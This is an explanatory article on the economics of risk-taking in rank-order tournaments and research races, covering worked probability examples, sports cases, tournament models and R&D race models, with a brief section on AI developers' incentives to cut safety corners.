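# Risk-taking by trailing competitors in research races and tournaments

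## Why a contestant who is behind may prefer a gamble

Many contests reward contestants by finishing place, not by how much each one produced. Economists call these rank-order tournaments, and they include sports championships, promotion contests inside firms, and research races, in which rivals compete to reach a discovery first or to stay ahead in quality. For the leader, an uncertain method mostly adds a risk of losing first place, but for a contestant who is behind, called a laggard, it can be the only way left to win. A laggard may therefore choose a method whose results are more spread out, even one that does worse on average. Economists have looked for this behavior, called variance-seeking, among athletes, chicken farmers, fund managers and research firms.

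In ice hockey, a team that is a goal down near the end often replaces its goalkeeper with a sixth attacker, leaving its own net empty. In *Pulling the Goalie*, Asness and Brown (2018) estimated from a National Hockey League season that such a team scores in 1.97% of ten-second spells and concedes in 4.30%, so the move worsens its goal difference on average. But losing by two goals is no worse in the standings than losing by one, and an equaliser is worth a great deal.

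A contestant who is behind may prefer a gamble when pay depends on rank rather than output. Suppose a contestant earns a fixed sum per unit of output, and a new method is equally likely to add 4 units or remove 4. Average pay stays the same, so anyone who dislikes an uncertain income will turn the method down. Under pay by rank, every losing result earns the same reward, and every winning result earns the same higher one. A laggard who gambles and fails therefore loses nothing more, while one who succeeds in overtaking gets the higher reward. Asness and Brown compare this position to that of an investor with a nearly expired right to buy a share at a price well above its current one. If the share price barely moves, the right expires worthless, so the investor wants the price to swing.

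### A worked example

Partway through a contest between two contestants, the laggard is on course to finish 2 units behind, but luck will push the final difference in scores up or down. The laggard wins if its own score minus the leader's is above zero. Suppose this difference follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with average *m* and standard deviation *s*. The standard deviation measures the curve's width, and about two-thirds of results fall within one standard deviation of the average. The laggard's chance of winning is then Φ(*m*/*s*), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *m*/*s*.

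With *m* = −2 and a standard deviation of 1, the laggard wins only if its result is two standard deviations better than its average, which happens 2.3% of the time. A method with a standard deviation of 2 raises the chance to 15.9%, and one with a standard deviation of 4 raises it to 30.9%. If this last method also lowers the laggard's average result by 1 unit, the laggard expects to lose by 3 but still wins 22.7% of the time, about ten times as often as with a standard deviation of 1. The average would have to fall by 6 units before the gamble became as bad as playing safe.

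The leader can do the same sum with the sign reversed:

| Method | Average cost | Standard deviation of final difference | Wins if 2 behind | Wins if 2 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 1 | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| Middling | 0 | 2 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Wide | 0 | 4 | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| Wide and costly | 1 | 4 | 22.7% | 59.9% |

A leader who adopts the method with the wider spread and lower average loses more than a third of its chance of winning. It should instead accept a lower average result in exchange for less variation. If the contest would otherwise have a standard deviation of 4, a leader who gives up 1 unit on average to reduce that to 1 raises its chance of winning from 69.1% to 84.1%. *Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (2015) similarly finds that favourites can win more often with a conservative plan that lowers their expected score. *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* (Skinner,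 2011) argues that a team protecting a lead should give its opponent 1 certain point rather than an even chance of 2. The average is the same, but the certain point makes a comeback less likely.

Skinner's general rule for games made up of many independent plays is to choose the plan with the highest ratio of expected final margin to the standard deviation of that margin. A trailing team's expected margin is negative, so a larger standard deviation raises the ratio toward zero. His example is a basketball team that makes half its two-point shots and 30% of its three-point shots, against an opponent that makes 55% of its two-pointers. Shooting only threes cuts the team's expected score by 10% and raises the variance of its score (the square of the standard deviation) by 90%. The switch improves the team's chance of winning once the deficit exceeds about 0.39 points for each possession left,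 which is roughly 4 points with ten possessions to go and 8 points with twenty.

### What the argument needs

A gamble benefits a contestant who is behind when the prize depends on rank, finishing further behind is not much worse, a risky method is available, and playing safe will not close the gap, though any of these conditions can fail to hold.

When pay depends on rank, the value of a gamble also depends on the number of prizes. *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* finds that riskier performance is the better choice when fewer than half the contestants win something, and safer performance when more than half do. If nine contestants in ten win a prize, an average contestant can win with an ordinary performance and, like a leader, has reason to play safe. If only one in ten wins, an ordinary performance is not enough, so the same contestant has reason to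 gamble, as someone who is behind does.

The incentive to gamble also depends on whether the person making the decision receives the prize. Hockey coaches whose teams are behind wait much longer to replace the goalkeeper with an extra attacker than Asness and Brown think they should, partly, the two argue, because coaches benefit from looking competent. A coach who does this ten minutes from the end and loses 0–5 faces harsh criticism, while one who tries it in the last minute and loses 1–2 can say that the team played hard. The two losses are equally worthless to the club, but the second is better for the coach. Incentives can differ in the same way in any organisation where employees choose the methods and owners collect the prize.

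The assumption that further losses do the laggard little harm is the condition most likely to fail outside sport. In the worked example, the wide method with the lower average gives the laggard a 22.7% chance of winning and the same chance of finishing more than 6 units behind, because the bell curve is symmetrical around −3. With the narrow method, a defeat that heavy almost never happens. If such a defeat means bankruptcy, and bankruptcy hurts the laggard as much as the prize would help, the laggard should decline the gamble, because it adds about 20 percentage points to the chance of winning and nearly 23 to the chance of bankruptcy.

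A gamble helps a laggard only if a risky method is available and it widens the spread of the *difference* between the two scores. If each contestant's result has a standard deviation of 2 and the two results are independent, a laggard 2 units behind wins 24% of the time. If both use the same method and it succeeds or fails for both together, the gap between them stays the same and the laggard never wins. A laggard can therefore gain by choosing a method whose success doesn't depend on the leader's, even if that method is no riskier. In the economist Luís Cabral's model of research competition, *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (2000), the laggard picks a less promising path than the leader's for this reason. His later paper, *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (2003), models the choice of how widely results vary, and finds that under certain conditions the leader takes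 the safe technology and the laggard the risky one.

The last factor is the size of the gap. Two level contestants each win half the time whatever the spread, so neither should accept a lower average result for a wider spread. A wide method whose average is 1 unit lower than the narrow method's becomes worthwhile once the contestant trails by more than a third of a unit. This threshold depends on the methods available, and the best choice is not always the one with the widest spread. Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004), in *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, found that a contestant should maximise variability from a weak position and minimise it from a strong one, but that an intermediate level is sometimes best from a position in between.

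Skinner's American football example has such a middle range. A team must advance a certain number of yards in the plays that remain, and it can choose a run that gains 3 yards nine times in ten, a short pass that gains 10 yards one time in four, or a very long pass that gains 50 yards one time in fifty. The averages are 2.7, 2.5 and 1 yard. The run is best while the team needs less than about 2.8 yards per remaining play, the short pass from there to about 4.9, and the long pass, by far the worst on average, beyond that. (The last boundary is rough, because a team that relies on the long pass usually needs only one to succeed.)

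With many plays left, a laggard should simply play as well as it can, because expected differences grow in proportion to the number of plays while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. A laggard that is very far behind may do better to stop competing, which is known as dropping out in models of research races. In the worked example, a laggard 20 units behind would win less than once in a million attempts, even if the wide method did not lower its average result.

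### Variance-seeking, corner-cutting and shared disaster risk

A trailing contestant's gamble, its carelessness and the danger it poses to others are separate, though discussions of races often treat them as one thing. Artificial intelligence (AI) provides an example of each.

Variance-seeking means preferring a wider spread of possible results. An AI developer whose models trail the best existing ones might put most of its computing power into an untried design instead of enlarging the standard one. The new design will probably produce a weaker model but has some chance of producing a much stronger one. The developer can take this gamble without skipping any safety tests.

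Corner-cutting means gaining speed by skipping safety work. For example, an AI developer cuts corners if it shortens its checks for dangerous capabilities to release a model a month earlier, even if its research method is entirely conventional.

Shared disaster risk is the chance that one contestant's failure also harms rivals and outsiders. For example, a model that helps criminals attack hospitals' computer systems harms people far outside the company that built it. The leader can cause such harm as easily as the laggard, and either can do so even after following all its own procedures. By contrast, an untried design that fails to learn harms only its developer.

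Extra spread in the score helps the laggard and hurts the leader, whereas extra speed, which raises the expected score, helps both. In the worked example, with the standard deviation at 1, adding 1 unit to the laggard's expected score raises its chance of winning from 2.3% to 15.9%, while adding it to the leader's instead raises the leader's chance from 97.7% to 99.9%. The gain is largest for a contestant half a unit behind, whose chance rises from 30.9% to 69.1%, and nearly as large for one level with its rival, whose chance rises from 50% to 84.1%. If skipping safety work increases speed, the temptation to skip it is strongest in a close race, and being far behind is no special reason to do so. Evidence that trailing hockey teams or fund managers gamble is therefore weak evidence that trailing laboratories neglect safety.

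A single decision can both save time and make the outcome less certain. *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2024) describes a salesperson who hurries to close a deal and promises delivery without checking the stock. An AI developer that skips a test which would have caught a faulty model does the same, and if the fault can injure outsiders, the decision also adds shared disaster risk. Rank pay does not discourage this added risk, because the prize goes to whoever finishes first and does not depend on outsiders' losses.

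### Incentives or psychology

In the worked example, the prize gives the trailing contestant a reason to gamble, even if they dislike risk. When a contest has only two outcomes, winning and losing, anyone who prefers winning should pick the method that wins more often, however cautious they are. Asness and Brown even call removing the goalkeeper an insurance move, because it lowers the risk of losing the game.

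The best-known psychological explanation for the same behaviour is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose that losing $100 hurts by 100 and losing $200 hurts by 180. A coin toss between losing $200 and losing nothing then hurts by 90 on average, less than the certain loss of $100, so the person takes the toss. Each further unit of gain also pleases less than the one before, so the same person prefers a sure gain to a coin toss with the same average. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) repeated the original questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries, and the results held for 94% of the items, though some effects were weaker. Those questions were about choices between sums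 of money, not about contests.

A related idea is the aspiration level, a target such as last year's result or the industry average. People and firms treat any result below this target as failure. Those that fall short look for changes and accept risky ones that might get them to the target, even when there is no rival or prize, while those above it leave things as they are.

A contestant who trails is usually also below its reference point and short of its target, so all of these accounts predict that laggards gamble and leaders play safe. Observing that pattern therefore doesn't show which account is right. A better test removes the rank prize but keeps the information about who is behind. Brookins and colleagues report that Dijk, Holmen and Kirchler did this in 2014 with a laboratory investment task. Followers favoured assets with a small chance of a large gain and leaders favoured the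 reverse, whether or not the pay was competitive, which suggests that people care about their standing even when it doesn't affect their pay. Another test uses a gamble that does not improve the chance of winning. Eriksen and Kvaløy ran a tournament in 2017 in which taking no risk was the best policy, but people still took more risk as the number of competitors grew, which the prize cannot explain.

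Some results also fit the psychological explanation poorly. Linde and Sonnemans (2012), cited in the same review, found the opposite of what prospect theory predicts when a peer's earnings were the reference point. Asness and Brown suggest that coaches may leave the goalkeeper in place too long because emptying the net when two goals down makes a third goal against them likely, which seems to lock in the loss. Dislike of losses can therefore explain either gambling or refusing to gamble, depending on which loss the person has in mind, so the theory is hard to refute with field data.

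The two kinds of explanation also suggest different remedies. If contestants gamble because of the prize, paying second place or penalizing heavy defeats should reduce the gambling. If they gamble because they hate being behind, those changes may have little effect, and hiding the rankings might do more.

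## Theory of one-off tournaments in which contestants choose risk

The worked example above fixed how hard the contestants try and varied only the spread of their results. In the standard economic model of a tournament, which Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen published in 1981, the spread is fixed and two contestants choose how hard to work. Luck raises or lowers what each produces, and the one with the higher output gets the larger prize. Later economists also let the contestants choose how much luck affects their output. Their conclusions depend largely on whether the choice of risk also changes how hard people work.

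### Effort, luck and the gap

In the version used here, a contestant's output is the sum of a head start, effort and luck. The head start can be greater ability or an earlier lead, since both enter the model in the same way. An extra unit of effort matters only when it turns a narrow loss into a win. The chance of that is the height of the bell curve for the difference between the two contestants' luck, at the point where that difference exactly cancels the gap between them.

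Suppose that effort *e* costs *e*²/2, so that one more unit costs about *e*. Each contestant keeps adding effort until that cost equals the prize times the chance that the unit decides the contest:

*e* = *V* × φ(*g*/*s*)/*s*

Here *V* is the difference between the winner's and the loser's pay, *g* is the gap, *s* is the standard deviation of the difference in luck, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The curve is symmetrical, so extra effort is equally likely to change the result for the leader and the laggard. Both therefore work equally hard, and the laggard does not close the gap by trying harder.

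Each contestant can now choose between a narrow method, whose luck has a variance of 0.5, and a wide one, whose luck has a variance of 3.5. Variances of independent luck add up, so *s* is 1 if both use the narrow method, 2 if one switches to the wide one, and 2.65 if both do. The table gives each side's effort per unit of prize.

| Gap | Both narrow | One wide | Both wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.199 | 0.151 |
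| 1 | 0.242 | 0.176 | 0.140 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.121 | 0.113 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.065 | 0.079 |

Extra luck discourages effort in a close contest because it reduces the influence of effort on who wins. It encourages effort in a lopsided contest, where the result would otherwise be nearly certain and contestants would have little reason to work. Effort peaks where *s* equals the gap.

### Leader safe, laggard risky

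*Less Risk, More Effort*, by Jacober and Santos-Pinto, credits an unpublished 1986 paper by the economist Stephen Bronars with the first analysis of tournaments in which contestants deliberately choose risk. His contestants move in sequence. With effort left aside, the model gives the familiar prediction that the trailing contestant tends to take the high-risk strategy to catch up, while the leader prefers the low-risk strategy to protect the lead.

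By the same reasoning as in the worked example, the leader and the trailing contestant have directly opposed interests in risk. If the two are level, however, neither has a reason to prefer the safer or the riskier method.

### An even contest can collapse

In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, Hvide (2002) models contestants who choose both the average and the spread of their output. In the only equilibrium, they take too much risk and make little effort. According to Brookins and colleagues' summary, contestants in the winner-take-all case take the maximum risk and make no effort, however large the prize.

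The first row of the table shows why. Two level contestants compete for a prize of 4, so each can expect to collect 2. If both use the narrow method, each spends 1.27 on effort and keeps 0.73. If both use the wide one, each spends 0.18 and keeps 1.82, because they have the same chance of winning but do much less work. Even if only one contestant switches from narrow to wide, the net gain of both rises to 1.68. The wide method therefore works as a tacit agreement to take it easy, and if contestants can widen the spread without limit, effort falls toward zero. The organiser pays the same prize and gets much less output.

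Both contestants choosing the riskier method is an equilibrium only if each sees the other's method before deciding how hard to work. Jacober and Santos-Pinto claim that the same equilibria survive when contestants choose risk and effort simultaneously, but a calculation for two evenly matched contestants contradicts this. If both use the riskier method and one switches unseen to the safer one, raising its effort from 0.60 to 0.79, it wins 53.8% of the time and its expected net payoff rises from 1.82 to 1.84. This small gain is enough to break the equilibrium. Hvide's result therefore applies better where rivals can observe the choice of method, as with a fund's published holdings or a firm's announced line of research, than where they cannot.

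### Why a leader may want risk

In *Risk Taking in Asymmetric Tournaments*, Kräkel and Sliwka (2004) model contestants of different abilities who first choose a low-risk or high-risk method, then see each other's choice and decide how hard to work. The choice of risk has two effects. The "likelihood effect" is the change in each contestant's chance of winning, on which the leader and laggard have opposing interests. The "effort effect" is the change in how hard both must work, and both prefer choices that let them work less.

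Suppose the gap is 1 and the laggard has chosen the wide method. Then *s* is 2 if the leader chooses the narrow method and 2.65 if it also chooses the wide one.

| Prize | Leader's method | Leader wins | Effort on each side | Cost of that effort | Leader's expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Narrow | 69.1% | 0.70 | 0.25 | 2.52 |
| 4 | Wide | 64.7% | 0.56 | 0.16 | 2.43 |
| 10 | Narrow | 69.1% | 1.76 | 1.55 | 5.37 |
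| 10 | Wide | 64.7% | 1.40 | 0.99 | 5.49 |

Gambling lowers the leader's chance of winning by 4.4 percentage points. With a prize of 4, this reduces the leader's expected winnings by 0.18 and its effort cost by only 0.09, so the leader plays safe and the standard pattern holds. With a prize of 10, the reductions are 0.44 and 0.56, so the leader gambles too. The leader switches at a prize of just under 8. The loss in expected winnings grows in proportion to the prize, but the cost of effort grows with the square of the prize, because a contestant works harder for a larger prize and each additional unit of effort costs more than the last.

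The laggard in this example prefers the wide method at either prize because it raises the chance of winning and reduces the work. In a close contest for a large prize, the leader and the laggard can therefore both choose the wide method.

Kräkel and Sliwka also describe the opposite case, in which a laggard far behind prefers the safe method. At a gap of 3, if both contestants use the safe method, the leader is almost certain to win and neither bothers to work. If the laggard gambles, it has a real chance of winning, so its own effort becomes worthwhile and the leader has to respond. The laggard then faces a contest that demands more effort. In the formulas of the discussion-paper version, Kräkel and Sliwka (2001), a laggard facing a large enough prize prefers the safe method because it avoids provoking the leader to work.

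This half of the result is much less reliable. With the numbers used here, the laggard prefers the narrow method only when the prize exceeds about 31. At a prize of 32, the formula gives each side an effort of 0.14, and the laggard wins about once in 740 contests. But a laggard that raised its effort to 5, at a cost of 12.5, would win 97% of the time, so these low efforts are not an equilibrium. The formula rules out gains only from small changes in effort, so it misses the gain from this large one. At this gap, low effort on both sides stops being an equilibrium once the prize passes about 9, far below the level at which the laggard would prefer the narrow method.

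If luck follows a bell curve and both efforts are true best replies, a slightly wider spread leaves the laggard better off for any parameter values. Much depends on whether such equilibria exist, and Kräkel and Sliwka refer readers to Lazear and Rosen for the conditions. The conclusion that a leader with a small lead may gamble is sturdier than the conclusion that a distant laggard will refuse to.

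### Few prizes make everyone gamble

In a contest with more than two contestants, a contestant can want more variance without being behind, for example when fewer than half of the contestants win a prize. Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler show in *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* that in this case the riskier method is a contestant's best choice whatever the others do.

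If the top tenth of a large field of equally good contestants win, and their results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the cutoff for a prize is 1.28 units above the average. Every contestant's expected result is therefore below the cutoff. A contestant that doubles its standard deviation raises its chance of winning from 10% to 26%. Even if doing so lowers its average by half a unit, its chance is still 19%.

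Every rival has the same reason to switch to the riskier method. Once all of them have switched, the cutoff rises, each contestant's chance of winning returns to 10%, and average output is half a unit lower than before. A contestant who then went back to the narrow method alone would win only 2% of the time. In a two-person contest, the cutoff for a contestant who is neither ahead nor behind is exactly the average, so there is no such pressure to take risks.

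In Christian Seel and Philipp Strack's *Gambling in contests* (2013), each contestant starts with the same stock, which then moves up and down at random. Contestants see only their own stock, so they don't know whether they are trailing. They may stop at any time and keep what they have, and must stop if their stock reaches zero. The highest final amount wins the only prize. The model does not include effort.

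Suppose each contestant starts with 100 and the random movement is fair. If a rival stops at once, the best reply is to play on until the amount reaches either 101 or zero. It reaches 101 first 100 times in 101, so this reply wins about 99% of the time. The rival can then respond by aiming a little higher, and so on. *Gambling in contests with random initial law* (Feng and Hobson, 2016) restates the result that, with two contestants, this process settles when each one's final amount is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and 200. An amount *x* then wins with probability *x*/200. Because this probability rises in a straight line, a further fair gamble within that range doesn't alter a contestant's chance of winning, and neither contestant has a reason to change strategy.

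Contestants take much more risk in equilibrium when there are more of them. Nutz and Zhang (2021), in *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, give a general formula for the equilibrium. With ten contestants who each start with 100 and compete for one prize, final amounts range up to 1,000. The average is still 100, but half the contestants end with less than 2, and fewer than a quarter end with more than they started with.

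Contestants keep playing even when the random movement is tilted against them. Seel and Strack found that average losses are greatest when the tilt is moderate, because contestants lose little by playing on when it is very slight and stop early when it is steep. Under the general formula, two contestants lose about 9% of their starting stock on average at the worst tilt, and ten lose about 54%. An owner who paid ten managers this way could lose more than half the money even if every manager behaved sensibly.

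### Changing the prizes

Much of this theory is meant to help whoever sets the prizes. The most direct way to reduce risk-taking is to share the money more evenly. Nutz and Zhang rank prize schemes from winner-take-all, the most unequal, to equal pay for everyone except the last contestant, and show that a more unequal scheme produces a riskier spread of final results. Moving part of the first prize to second place makes a scheme more equal. In the ten-person contest above, paying nine equal prizes and nothing to the last contestant cuts the average loss from 54% to less than 2% at the same tilt. The highest amount anyone aims for in the fair version of the game falls from 1,000 to 111.

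The best prize scheme depends on which result the organiser cares about. Nutz and Zhang find that an organiser who wants the best possible first place, such as a firm commissioning one design, should always use winner-take-all prizes, because the organiser keeps only the top result and wider variation improves it. In a fair game with ten contestants, an organiser who cares about the fifth-best result does best with equal prizes for the top seven. Raising the field's average, the winner's quality or the middle contestants' performance requires different prizes, so whether risk is "excessive" depends on the organiser's goal.

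Gilpatric (2009), in *Risk Taking in Contests and the Role of Carrots and Sticks*, keeps the prize for first place and adds a penalty for last, which lets the organiser control effort and risk separately. In a large field, for example, the organiser could give a bonus to the top tenth and a penalty to the bottom tenth. Extra effort makes a bonus more likely and a penalty less likely, so both encourage it. Doubling the spread raises an average contestant's chance of a bonus from 10% to 26%, and raises its chance of a penalty by the same amount, so the gamble gains nothing if the two are equally large. The organiser can therefore adjust the incentive to work through the total of the bonus and penalty, and the incentive to gamble through the difference between them. This is impossible with only two contestants, because the loser is always last and the penalty only widens the gap between winning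 and losing.

However, a penalty for last place does little to restrain a contestant who is already losing badly. A contestant 2 units below the average of the large field lands in the bottom tenth 76% of the time with the narrow method and 64% of the time with the doubled spread, so the penalty gives it another reason to gamble. To deter such a contestant, the organiser would have to punish the size of the failure instead of the rank, and pay would no longer depend purely on rank.

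Hvide proposes a scheme that gives the highest prize to the contestant with the most moderate output. This can sustain low risk and high effort, and he suggests it may explain workplace norms that seem to reward mediocrity. His collapse result may also help explain why firms rarely base executives' pay on performance relative to rivals.

In more recent models, gambling does less harm. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, let contestants choose effort and add any fair gamble to it, provided that final output cannot fall below zero. Winner-take-all prizes then produce the most effort for a wide range of cost functions, nearly the reverse of Hvide's conclusion. The results differ because of the floor at zero. A fair gamble must average out to the effort behind it, so with the floor a contestant who has done no work has nothing to gamble, whereas in Hvide's model that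 contestant can still draw a very high number. *Gambling in Contests* (2022), a working paper that shares its title with Seel and Strack's, finds that under the same kind of floor, allowing gambling can raise both effort and contestants' earnings.

Kim and colleagues also describe work by Fang and Noe on promotion contests between people of unequal ability. In these contests, sharing prizes more evenly reduces risk-taking and improves the choice of whom to promote. Risk-taking helps weaker candidates win, so an employer may have reason to discourage it even if it doesn't reduce output.

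### Which assumptions carry the prediction

The prediction that the trailing contestant takes risks and the leader plays safe holds most clearly when two contestants compete for one prize, their luck is independent, both know who is ahead, and the choice of risk has little effect on effort. The last condition holds if effort is already spent, as in the final minutes of a match, or if the prize is modest compared with the burden of working for it. Hockey teams nearly meet these conditions, which is one reason sport is a good place to look for the pattern.

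When the conditions are relaxed, contestants who are not trailing may gamble too. The leader may do so when the contest is close, the prize is large and rivals can see each other's methods. When there are many contestants and few can win, everyone may gamble, including those who are level or slightly ahead. Researchers therefore cannot infer from gambling in a crowded field that the gambler was trailing.

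The likelihood effect can reverse when one side finds effort easier than the other. In the models above, both sides work equally hard, so extra luck can only help the laggard. When their efforts differ, a change in risk also changes the difference between them. Kräkel (2008), in *Optimal risk taking in an uneven tournament game with risk averse players*, derives conditions under which the leader raises its chance of winning by adding risk and the laggard raises its chance by removing it. For example, extra luck may make the laggard reduce its effort much more than the leader does, which widens the gap in output. If that gap grows by a larger proportion than the spread of luck, the added risk lowers the laggard's chance of winning.

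Beliefs also matter, because contestants act on the gap they think exists. Jacober and Santos-Pinto model a contest between an overconfident contestant and an equally able rival who judges both their abilities correctly. If the overconfident contestant is sure enough that it is better, it plays safe to protect a lead it does not have, while the rival gambles. The overconfident contestant also works less and is less likely to win. A laggard that does not know it is behind may therefore behave like a leader, which would seem to contradict the theory to an observer who knows the true gap.

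Evidence discussed later adds two further complications. Nieken and Sliwka found that the link between ability and risk is less simple when the contestants' luck is correlated, and in Taylor's study of fund managers, leaders take more risk than laggards when there are interim reviews. With so many exceptions, the theory can be made to fit almost any pattern after the fact. It can be tested only if, before looking at who gambled, researchers record the size of the gap, the number of prizes and what the contestants knew about each other.

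## Theory of research races in which firms choose risk

The tournaments described so far have a single finish, but research firms compete for years, and every success or failure changes the gap between them. A laggard that gambles and fails can gamble again, the leader can react, and either firm can give up. Economists therefore model a research race as a sequence of decisions that depend on the gap. They usually look for a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each firm's strategy depends only on the current state of the race and is a best reply to its rival's strategy from every state.

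### Races between equals

In the simplest models, two firms start out equal, with neither ahead. Each chooses a research project, and the one with the better result wins the whole market. Society uses only the best invention, so it also benefits from a wide spread of results. Economists use these models to study whether competition pushes firms to take more risk than is best for society.

*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) gives an example in which firm B's project will produce a quality anywhere between 4 and 5, with every value equally likely. Firm A can choose the same range or a wider one from 3 to 6. Suppose the winner earns an amount equal to its quality and the loser earns nothing. Firm A wins half the time with either range, but its wins are larger with the wide one, so its expected earnings rise from 2.33 to 2.61. Firm B's expected earnings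 fall from 2.33 to 2.28, because a result near 5 no longer guarantees a win. Firm A therefore gains 0.28 from choosing the wide range, while society gains only 0.22. If the wider project cost an extra 0.25, firm A would still choose it, and society would be worse off.

Dasgupta and Maskin's proof requires that high results not be too rare (roughly, a result twice as good must be more than half as likely). Klette and de Meza (1986), in *Is the Market Biased Against Risky R&D?*, reach a similar conclusion for a winner-take-all patent race. If early and late invention times are equally likely, competing firms never take less risk than society would want, and may take more. But Cabral (1994), in *Bias in Market Research-and-Development Portfolios*, finds that competing firms take too little risk. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the assumptions about prizes and possible results.

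Firms may also choose projects that are too similar to each other. Suppose two firms each try a method that works half the time, and they split a prize of 1 if both succeed. If they use the same method, and it works for both or for neither, the invention arrives half the time and each firm expects 0.25. If one switches to an independent method with the same chance of success, the invention arrives 75% of the time and each expects 0.375. The firm that switches gains only 0.125 of the total gain of 0.25, so if the unusual method costs an extra 0.2, it won't switch even though society would benefit. Dasgupta and Maskin find this bias in a model where unusual projects cost more. When all projects cost the same, firms have no reason to crowd together. *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (Das and Klein, 2020) describes a 1986 model by Bhattacharya and Mookherjee in which equal firms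 that are not too cautious specialise completely, which is also best for society.

In newer work, firms can also pay to improve their average result. In Whitmeyer's *Distributional Competition* (2026), equal contestants choose any distribution of results, and better distributions cost more. For a broad class of costs, more unequal prizes raise average output and make output riskier. In his model of a research race, breakthroughs come sooner than is efficient because firms spend too much to be first.

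No firm trails the others in any of these models. When the firms gamble, they do so because a better invention earns more or because they want to finish early, so here too, gambling does not show that a firm is behind.

### The value of being ahead

*Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, published in *Management Science*, is an early model with a gap between competitors. Two firms compete through two stages of innovation. The leader invests more, and the follower is more likely to choose a risky path over a safer one that takes the same effort on average. Cabral's 2003 paper, described earlier, reaches a similar result for a race with an unlimited number of periods. In *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004), the players' choices affect how much the gap varies but not its average movement. Patient players take risks when far enough behind and play safe when far enough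 ahead.

In these models, the trailing firm's reason to gamble comes from the value of each position, not from a deadline. A position's value is the average payoff per period that a firm can expect from there on, with later periods counting for less. Suppose a firm earns 1 in each period when it is ahead, 0.5 when level and nothing when behind. In each period, the gap has a 12.5% chance of moving one step in the firm's favour and the same chance of moving one step against it. A payoff in the next period counts for 16/17, or about 94%, as much as the same payoff now.

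| Position | Payoff now | Value | Gain from moving up a step | Loss from slipping a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 behind | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 1 behind | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Level | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 ahead | 1 | 0.750 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| 2 ahead | 1 | 0.875 | 0.063 | 0.125 |

A laggard in this example gains twice as much by moving up a step as it loses by slipping one, so it would accept a method that widens the gap almost two times in three. The leader loses twice as much by slipping a step as it gains by moving up one, so it would refuse an even gamble. Economists call the laggard's value function convex because each step up is worth more than the last, and the leader's concave because each step up is worth less.

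The curve bends this way because leads do not last. A firm one step ahead earns 1 now, but its position is worth only 0.75 because its rival may catch up. A firm one step behind earns nothing now, but its position is worth 0.25 because it may take the lead. Cabral's paper on correlated research derives the general rule for races in which the total payoff is constant and the gap is equally likely to move either way. The value function is concave where the current payoff exceeds the value of the position and convex where it is lower.

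This pattern depends on how payoffs change with the gap. Suppose a one-step lead gives the leader 0.55 and the laggard 0.45, while a two-step lead drives the laggard out of the market, making the payoffs 1 and 0. If the firms barely look beyond the next period, a leader one step ahead gains 0.45 by advancing and loses only 0.05 by being caught, so it will gamble. The laggard has the opposite interest and will play safe. Cabral rules out such cases by assuming one of three conditions: the leader is already far enough ahead to earn the maximum, the firms are impatient and each extra step of lead adds less to profit than the last, or the firms are very patient and any lead earns more than half the total.

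### When both firms gamble

If total payoffs are constant, the two firms can never both want to gamble at the same gap, because whatever one gains the other loses. Cabral and Anderson give a simple condition under which both firms take risks while neither is far ahead, so that one soon becomes dominant. This requires the two firms together to earn more when one is ahead than when they are level.

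Suppose two firms with equally good products cut their prices until neither makes a profit, but a firm one step ahead earns 1 and its rival earns nothing. If both play safe, they stay level and earn nothing. If both choose methods that soon put one of them ahead, each expects to earn 0.5. Both therefore prefer that one of them pull ahead, even though neither is trailing.

Evenly matched contestants in Hvide's model also both gamble, but they do so to avoid hard work. These firms gamble to escape a price war, and would even if their research effort were fixed. A closely matched pair of firms may therefore take more risk than a pair with a clear leader, the opposite of what we would expect if only laggards gambled.

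### Choosing a different path from the leader

In Cabral's correlation paper, each firm has a fixed research budget and chooses only where to spend it. His example is two laboratories looking for a better superconductor, a material that carries electric current without resistance. Each chooses one type of ceramic to test, and success depends on the ceramic rather than on who tests it. In the simplest case, there are two ceramics, and each has an even chance of working.

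If both laboratories test the same ceramic, both advance one step or neither does, so the gap doesn't change. If they test different ones, there is a 25% chance that only the leader succeeds and the gap widens, a 25% chance that only the laggard succeeds and the gap narrows, and a 50% chance that both succeed or both fail and the gap stays the same. The choice of ceramic doesn't affect either laboratory's average progress.

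The laggard wants the gap to change and the leader does not, so the leader tries to choose the same ceramic as the laggard, while the laggard tries to choose a different one. If they choose simultaneously, this is the game of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, each laboratory picks a ceramic at random. They choose different ones half the time, so the gap has a 12.5% chance of widening and a 12.5% chance of narrowing, as in the table above.

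Now suppose one ceramic works 50% of the time and the other 45%. With the same payoffs and discounting as before, the leader chooses the better ceramic about 64% of the time and the laggard about 36%. Each period, the gap has a 14.3% chance of widening and a 12.8% chance of narrowing. The laggard gives up some expected progress to be different from the leader, so on average it falls further behind. Economists call this tendency "increasing dominance." In most earlier models it arises because the leader works harder, but here both firms spend the same amount.

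The worse ceramic's results vary no more than the better one's, so researchers who measured the riskiness of each laboratory's project separately would miss this behaviour.

Cabral says that both firms choose the better path once that path's advantage is large enough. This can be true of a laggard that still earns something and would lose by falling further behind, but not of one that already earns nothing. If such a laggard always followed the leader's path, the gap would never change and it would never earn anything, so any independent path with some chance of success would be better. In the example, if the two ceramics worked 90% and 10% of the time, the laggard would almost always choose the less reliable one.

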